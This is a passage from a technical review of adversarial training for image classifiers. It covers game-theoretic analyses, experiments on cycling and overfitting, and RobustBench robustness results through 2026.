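The attack reverses the meaning of a non-robust feature, the new classifier learns the reversed meaning, and the next attack reverses it back. Balcan and colleagues prove that the feature's weight cannot be positive for two rounds in a row or negative for two rounds in a row. They also prove that the weights never converge if the penalty is large enough and there are enough non-robust features with bounded variance and 0 < 2μ_i < ε.

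The game nevertheless has at least one Nash equilibrium, and the classifier is the same in every equilibrium. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by −kμ_i, which brings its mean to zero. The feature is then useless, so the classifier gives it zero weight. Perturbing it now has no effect on the classifier's output, so the attacker has no reason to change the attack. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium gives zero weight to all non-robust features. A full-size attack would serve the attacker equally well, but changing the weights would then improve the classifier's performance.

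Direct minimisation of the worst-case loss also finds a robust classifier. For a linear classifier, the worst attack turns the hinge loss into

max(0, 1 − k w·u + ε Σ|w_i|)

A weight on feature i improves the average margin by at most |μ_i||w_i|, while an attack can reduce the margin by ε|w_i|. For a non-robust feature, the reduction is at least as large as the gain, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the optimal weight is zero. In a simulation with 2,000 features, one feature was robust and agreed with the label 70% of the time, and the rest were non-robust. Direct minimisation gave 70% accuracy with or without an attack. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack.

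In an experiment on ordinary adversarial training, Balcan and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps that a linear classifier for the digits 0 and 1 takes against each attack. With one step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as directly minimising the worst-case loss. Compared with one step, two steps lowered accuracy under attack by 10 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 20. Danskin's theorem explains the one-step result, which they call surprising. As long as no weight is zero, the gradient of the loss with the worst-case attack held fixed equals the gradient of the worst-case loss, so the first step is the same in both methods. Later steps use an outdated attack. Mądry and colleagues take one step per attack, which largely avoids this problem.

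### Do equilibria need randomised classifiers?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that the game has no equilibrium when classifier and attacker are both deterministic, and that some randomised classifier outperforms any deterministic one. Balcan and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the attackers' objectives. Pinot's attacker leaves an image alone if no perturbation would change its label, whereas Balcan's perturbs it anyway, as PGD does in adversarial training.

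A small example shows why randomness can help. Suppose that perturbation δ₁ fools only classifier C₁, and δ₂ fools only C₂. If the defender uses C₁, the attacker picks δ₁. The defender would then switch to C₂, the attacker would switch to δ₂, and the cycle would repeat forever. But if the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each image, and the attacker must choose a perturbation before the toss, each attack fails half the time.

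*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends this to random strategies for both players and proves that the order of play then does not affect the value of the game. So approximate equilibria always exist, meaning that for any tolerance, there is a pair of random strategies where neither player can gain more than that tolerance by switching strategy.

The classifier moves first, so a defender only has to minimise the worst-case loss, not find an equilibrium. Bungert and Schmitt list proofs that a minimiser exists for binary classification with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and for several extensions. These proofs assume that the classifier isn't restricted to a particular kind of network. The minimiser is usually not unique.

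Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy for their randomised defence on CIFAR-10 under adaptive PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The 55% figure depends on how well the attack averaged over the defence's random draws.

### Different losses for attacker and defender

The attacker wants a wrong label, so the natural payoff is the 0–1 loss. This loss has no useful gradient, so both players normally use the cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, because the classifier gives the correct label of a misclassified image a probability of at most ½.

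Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this replacement suits the defender but not the attacker. A defender who pushes an upper bound down also limits the error beneath it. An attacker who pushes the bound up may not cause any error at all. Here are two possible perturbations of the same image, with ten labels:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
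|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong label | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy, base 2 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Lead of the wrong label's raw score | −1.79 | +0.11 |
| Predicted label | Correct | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy picks A and fails, although B would have succeeded. Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the lead of a wrong label over the correct one. The largest lead over all wrong labels and all allowed perturbations is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. Their method, BETA, runs a separate gradient attack for each wrong label and keeps the result with the largest lead. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, so the two objectives no longer sum to zero and no single payoff f describes the game.

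The zero-sum version still gives a guarantee of robustness, although Robey and colleagues also claim that it voids all such guarantees. If an allowed perturbation causes an error, its cross-entropy is at least 1, so the maximum over all perturbations is at least 1. The worst-case cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case error, and a classifier that makes it small is robust, as Mądry and colleagues had pointed out. In the table, this bound is 1.32, while the non-zero-sum version gives a tighter one of 1.15. Both bounds are valid if the attacker finds the true maximum. There is also a limit to how far the cross-entropy attack can go wrong, because with ten labels any value above log₂ 10, or about 3.32, forces an error.

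In zero-sum adversarial training, Danskin's theorem allows the trainer to hold the perturbation fixed when differentiating the loss, because the perturbation maximises the same loss that the weights w minimise. In BETA, the non-zero-sum version, the perturbation maximises a different function, so its dependence on w can contribute to the derivative. BETA's training step leaves that contribution out. Robey and colleagues leave the convergence analysis to future work.

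BETA works well as an attack. On nine strong CIFAR-10 classifiers, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack after 30 steps, while AutoAttack uses four attacks and many more steps. Training with BETA avoided the loss of robustness that occurs when standard adversarial training continues too long. When Robey and colleagues stopped each method at its best point, the resulting classifiers were about equally robust.

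### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

In November 2026, Bungert and Schmitt approached the problem of ties in another way. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and allow the classifier to be any function q(u) with values between 0 and 1. The loss is |q(u) − k|. For an image with label 0, the worst loss within the budget is the highest value of q nearby, which can be split into two parts:

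max of q near u = q(u) + (max of q near u − q(u))

The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is how far the attacker can raise q. The same holds for images with label 1, with the minimum of q in place of the maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty that measures how much q varies within ε of the data. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, the penalty comes from data close to the decision boundary, so it behaves like a measure of the boundary's length.

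In this form, the problem is convex in q, so every local minimum is global. But the penalty contains a maximum, so it is not differentiable everywhere. Bungert and Schmitt derive all of its subgradients for continuous q. Each subgradient assigns to every image a probability distribution over the points within the budget, concentrated on those where q is highest or lowest. When several attacks are equally strong, a subgradient can therefore spread its weight over them, much as DDi averages their gradients.

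They describe the result as a first step and suggest it could lead to algorithms that update the classifier and these distributions together, with a convex-concave payoff. The payoff is convex in the values of q, but a neural network's outputs are not a convex function of its weights, so a network trained by gradient steps can still stop at a poor solution.

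## Experiments on adversarial training

In theory, a classifier and an attacker could cycle, with each retraining undoing the one before. Something like this happens when the classifier retrains fully between attacks. In standard adversarial training, where the two alternate after every batch, the loss on attacked training images falls steadily. The classifier can still become less robust on new images, and researchers disagree about whether the game between classifier and attacker causes this.

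### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra gave the classifier and the attacker long alternating turns. They trained an MNIST classifier on clean digits and used FGSM to alter the digits to fool it. They then retrained the classifier on an equal mixture of clean and altered digits, attacked the new classifier, and repeated the procedure for 80 rounds. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so this report halves their published attack budgets to match the usual 0–1 scale.

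The undefended classifier mislabelled 2.6% of clean digits. Its error rate under FGSM was 44.6% at ε = 0.05 and 98.5% at ε = 0.2. The table shows error rates at ε = 0.1. The first attack targets the undefended classifier, the second targets the classifier after round 1, and so on.

| Classifier | Clean digits | First attack | Second attack | 80th attack | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
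| Undefended | 2.6% | 93.3% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| After round 1 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 6.7% | 81.6% |
| After round 2 | 0.8% | 90.4% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 84.0% |
| After round 80 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |

Each of the early classifiers resisted only the attack it had just trained on. The classifier from round 2 mislabelled 90.4% of the images from the first attack, which the previous classifier had classified almost perfectly. Balcan and colleagues proved that similar reversals can continue forever in a linear game. In these experiments they weakened, and by round 80 a new attack fooled the classifier on only 13.1% of digits.

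Some of that improvement is probably not real robustness. At ε = 0.2, a new FGSM attack on the round-80 classifier caused only 3.1% errors, fewer than at ε = 0.1. But images from the first attack, made for the undefended classifier, caused 68.8% errors on the round-80 classifier, so the new attack failed to find perturbations that fool this classifier. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, and Hamm and Mehra's tables include no multi-step attack that could have tested for it.

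### A penalty on sensitivity

Hamm and Mehra then shortened the turns, so that the classifier took one gradient step per attack. A one-step attack depends on the classifier's weights, and changing the weights also changes the attack. Danskin's theorem lets the trainer ignore this dependence when the attack is the worst possible one, but a single step rarely finds that. Hamm and Mehra therefore included the dependence in the classifier's gradient. If the attack moves an image by c times the gradient of the loss L, the result is the same as holding the perturbation δ fixed and minimising

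L + (c/2)|∇_δ L|²

The second term penalises the classifier when small changes to the image have a large effect on the loss.

The same idea stops the cycling in the game xy. The gradient in y is x, so the min-player now minimises xy + (c/2)x². At γ = 1, the trace of J changes from 0 to −c while the determinant stays at 1, and the players spiral inwards if the steps are small enough.

The next table gives each classifier's highest error rate on MNIST under the FGSM attacks that Hamm and Mehra report, whether made for that classifier or for an earlier one. The last column is for attacks by a neural network trained to produce perturbations.

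| ε | 80 rounds of retraining | One step per attack | One step, with penalty | With penalty, under attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.10 | 13.1% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 95.6% |
| 0.15 | 35.2% | 13.0% | 14.4% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 68.8% | 35.5% | 22.1% | 100% |

The penalty lowered the worst error at three of the four budgets. It gave almost no protection against the attack network, even though that network's perturbations had the same limits on each pixel. The classifier had learned to resist FGSM, but many other perturbations within the budget still fooled it.

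On CIFAR-10, the penalty brought no consistent gain. At the smallest budget, error under a new FGSM attack was 48.1% with the penalty, 45.6% without it and 58.8% after 40 rounds of full retraining. At the largest budget, error was lowest after the 40 rounds, at 33.8%, compared with 46.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it.

### Training against an attack network

The attack network has three hidden layers of 300 units. It takes an image and its correct label and returns an altered image within the budget. Like a GAN's discriminator, it keeps its weights between updates, so training a classifier alongside it is the kind of game that the theorems on GDA cover.

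Hamm and Mehra trained MNIST classifiers in this way, once with ordinary alternating gradient steps and once with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights. They then trained a new attack network against each finished classifier. For ε up to 0.15, the classifiers' error rate under the new attack was at most 3.2% with either method. At ε = 0.2, it was 89.7% after ordinary alternating steps and 36.4% after penalised training.

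They explain the gap by the kind of solution each method finds, since alternating steps search for a local Nash point, which need not be a global minimax point. The test errors of the two methods settled at different levels, which fits this explanation. But they report no gradient sizes or eigenvalues, and a steady test error does not show that the weights have stopped changing.

Training against a learned attacker may also give too little protection against other kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers trained against attack networks had error rates of 72–78% under FGSM, hardly better than the undefended classifier's 77–82%. Hamm and Mehra suggest training against the strongest of several kinds of attack at once, but leave this to future work because of the computation it would need.

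### Training against PGD

PGD training avoids the long turns that caused the reversals. When Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers this way, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the published curves show no sign of cycling. On CIFAR-10, the loss also dropped sharply each time they reduced the step size for the weights.

Adversarial training can progress steadily only if the inner search reliably finds strong attacks. PGD reached similar losses from many random starts, which suggests that it does. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps. The perturbations from different starts were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed far above its value at a random point within the budget. High-loss perturbations are thus spread widely around an image, and a gradient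 search from almost anywhere can reach one. The final losses were also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones, so training had reduced the loss at the maxima that PGD can find.

Network size also mattered. Very small MNIST networks learned to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust boundary has to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side, which takes a more complicated shape than separating only the images.

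Their robust accuracies from 2017 were as follows:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Stronger attacks do more damage here, as expected. Attacks built on a separately trained copy of the network did less damage than attacks on the network itself, leaving accuracy at 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The classifier from Hamm and Mehra's 80th round showed the opposite order. The CIFAR-10 result has also held up well, since later, stronger attacks lowered accuracy only to about 44%.

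### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD takes a lot of computation because each step of the attack requires another gradient. FGSM needs just one, but a classifier trained on FGSM images can learn to resist only FGSM. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses during training while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

Mądry and colleagues had seen the result of this failure in classifiers trained with large FGSM budgets. They explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of images, which the network can learn to recognise. For example, a network could classify an image correctly when every pixel has moved by the full ε, but wrongly when the pixels have moved half as far, and FGSM never generates the second image. With a small budget, the loss is often close to linear in the image, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and the problem is less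 severe.

The failure occurs because the inner search is too short, not because training is cycling. The training loss can look excellent throughout, and the failure shows up only when the classifier is tested with a stronger attack.

Researchers still study single-step training because it needs much less computation. *SORA* (2026) adds second-order information to the attack with little extra computation. With a small network and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, it reached 35.5% accuracy under strong attacks and 84.9% on clean images for a medical image dataset. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 18.6% and 57.3%.

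### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also overfit, even when the attacks are strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy on attacked test images throughout training. They lowered the learning rate, the step size for the weights, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

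They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried:

| Data | ε on the 0–255 scale | Best accuracy under PGD | Final accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Ordinary classifiers, by contrast, usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they have fitted the training set.

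The simplest remedy is to stop training early, and doing so changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers saw as a large advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues showed that this figure depended on using an early checkpoint. TRADES fell to 49.4% when training ran to the end, while plain PGD training reached 56.8% when it also stopped early. Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, which makes the figures slightly optimistic.

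No other remedy they tried was clearly better than early stopping when used alone. Weight penalties and standard data augmentation reduced the overfitting to varying degrees but did not beat it. Adding unlabelled images gave a more robust classifier at some checkpoints, though its accuracy varied widely from one pass to the next. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden steps only made the decline smoother, and the best accuracy was lower.

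Rice and colleagues also tested whether double descent, the finding that test error can rise and then fall again as networks grow, explained the overfitting. Robust test error followed this pattern when they varied network size. But larger networks still overfitted during training, so double descent did not explain it.

### Overfitting as an imbalance between the players

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute overfitting in adversarial training to the game between the classifier and the attacker. They argue that the two are balanced while the learning rate is high, but that a lower rate lets the classifier fit finer details and overpower the attacker on the training images by memorising them.

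In their main test, they varied when the learning rate fell. If it never fell, robust accuracy stayed roughly level to the end of training, with no overfitting. Whenever they lowered it, overfitting began at once, and larger reductions made it worse.

They use non-robust features, the predictive patterns that an attacker can easily change, to explain why memorising attacked images would harm the classifier on new ones. Suppose an attacker adds dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat, and the classifier labels it a dog. After the learning rate falls, the classifier memorises the altered photograph as a cat, and so learns to treat those dog-like patterns as evidence of a cat. An attacker can then make the classifier label a new photograph of a dog as a cat by adding patterns that belong to dogs, which is easier than adding those of another animal.

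This account makes several predictions that Wang and colleagues could check:

- **Memorised attacks.** They saved attacked training images that fooled the classifier after 60 passes. If the learning rate stayed high, later versions of the classifier got fewer than 25% of them right. After a reduction, they got most of them right.
- **Planted patterns.** Adding stronger non-robust features to the training images made robust accuracy on test images fall further after a reduction. Without one, the effect was much smaller.
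- **Missing patterns.** As overfitting grew, attacked test images contained fewer features of the class that the classifier mistook them for.
- **Reversed errors.** If attacks had often turned training cats into dogs before the reduction, more test dogs became cats afterwards. This correlation was close to zero when the learning rate stayed high.

The reversed errors are the most telling result and support the part of the account about memorised features, because few other explanations would predict that errors in one direction during training lead to errors in the opposite direction on new images. Wang and colleagues use "balance" more loosely, to mean that robust accuracy stays level, and they do not test whether the players are near a stationary point or a local minimax point.

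The theory of GDA does not predict the decline either. Lowering the classifier's learning rate while keeping the attack the same resembles raising the timescale ratio γ, which should help the players reach a local minimax point. However, that point is defined by the payoff on the training images, so a classifier can approach it and still do worse on images outside the training set.

As the attack strength used in training grew from 0 to 20 on the 0–255 scale, overfitting increased up to about 10 and then declined. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak attacker leaves few non-robust features to memorise, while a very strong one produces images that even a classifier with a low learning rate cannot fit.

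### Rebalancing and rival explanations

If imbalance is the cause, weakening the classifier or strengthening the attacker should help. In their method, ReBAT, Wang and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a smaller factor and kept a slowly moving average of the classifier's weights. They also penalised the current classifier when its predictions differed from those of the averaged one, much as Nowinowski and Krawiec did with GAN generators. The table compares ReBAT with other methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using the same small network and AutoAttack.

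| Method | At the best checkpoint | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Softened labels and averaged weights | 49.8% | 49.4% |
| Training that also perturbs the weights | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% |

ReBAT removed the overfitting and was the most robust method in the table. With strong data augmentation, extending training from 200 to 500 passes raised its final accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3%. A variant that also strengthened the attacker after the learning rate fell reached 51.4% at the end of ordinary training, but its accuracy on clean images was three percentage points lower.

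Averaging the weights alone did not prevent the decline, which suggests that the weights were drifting towards worse solutions rather than circling a good one. If they had been circling a good solution, their average should have stayed close to it, as it often does in a GAN.

Methods based on other explanations also remove most of the overfitting, so the success of ReBAT does not establish the cause. Some researchers compare the overfitting to memorising wrong labels, which would explain why softened labels help. Others point to the shape of the loss, which becomes much sharper around the final weights. Perturbing the weights during training counters this sharpening. *On robust overfitting* (2023) attributes the overfitting to the distribution of perturbed images that adversarial training creates.

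Wang and colleagues object that theories borrowed from ordinary training cannot explain why ordinary classifiers hardly overfit when their learning rate falls. They reinterpret the remedies proposed by rival theories as ways of rebalancing the classifier and the attacker, since softened labels and flatter losses both make attacked images harder to memorise. Their account is therefore broad, but hard to distinguish from its rivals by comparing remedies.

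### The best robust accuracy in 2026

Most of the progress since 2017 has come from more data and larger networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two are forms of PGD, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the last is a random search that uses no gradients. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy found for each classifier.

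The table lists selected CIFAR-10 entries at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The networks are all WideResNets, and the two numbers give their depth and width.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
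| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first entry is Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, and the second is Rice and colleagues' version with early stopping. The three entries for the 70-16 network show how much additional images help, although other details of training also changed. Generative models have thus contributed to robustness mainly by supplying training images, which is the benefit Liu and Hsieh claimed for the generator in Rob-GAN.

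The last entry was still the best in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first in June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher record, 75.28%, for a modified version of the same network. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. Accuracy fell to 73.10% when testers computed gradients using a differentiable approximation of the modified operation.

For ImageNet, the leaderboard's best accuracy under attack is 62.12%, with perturbations limited to half the size allowed for CIFAR-10. The best published result appears to be higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group with a similar list of names, trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Its accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack on 5,000 test images and 83.9% on clean images.

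Their method, AdvXL, still uses PGD but saves computation by starting with a weak attacker. The standard version trains mostly on small images with one PGD step, then briefly on full-size images with three. In tests with a smaller network, using two or three steps in the first stage made almost no difference. Catastrophic overfitting did not occur at this small budget even with one step in both stages, since accuracy under a 20-step attack was still 50.6%, compared with 52.5% for the standard method.

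AdvXL also generalised across attacks far better than Hamm and Mehra's classifiers. It trained only against attackers with an L∞ limit, but it improved on the previous best results by 14 percentage points under an L2 limit and 13 under an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the pixel changes.

Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the RobustBench classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture where published results existed. On average, the robust classifiers were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

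Learned attacks have not replaced PGD, which Rob-GAN also uses. The highest RobustBench entry whose title mentions a learned attack is LAS-AT, which ranks 43rd on CIFAR-10 with 57.61% using a 70-16 network. The same network had reached 57.14% in 2020, also without additional images. On the smaller 34-10 network, LAS-AT scored 56.26%, compared with 56.17% for earlier training that also perturbs the weights. Another defence that learns to generate varied attacks scored 34.95%, but with a much smaller network.
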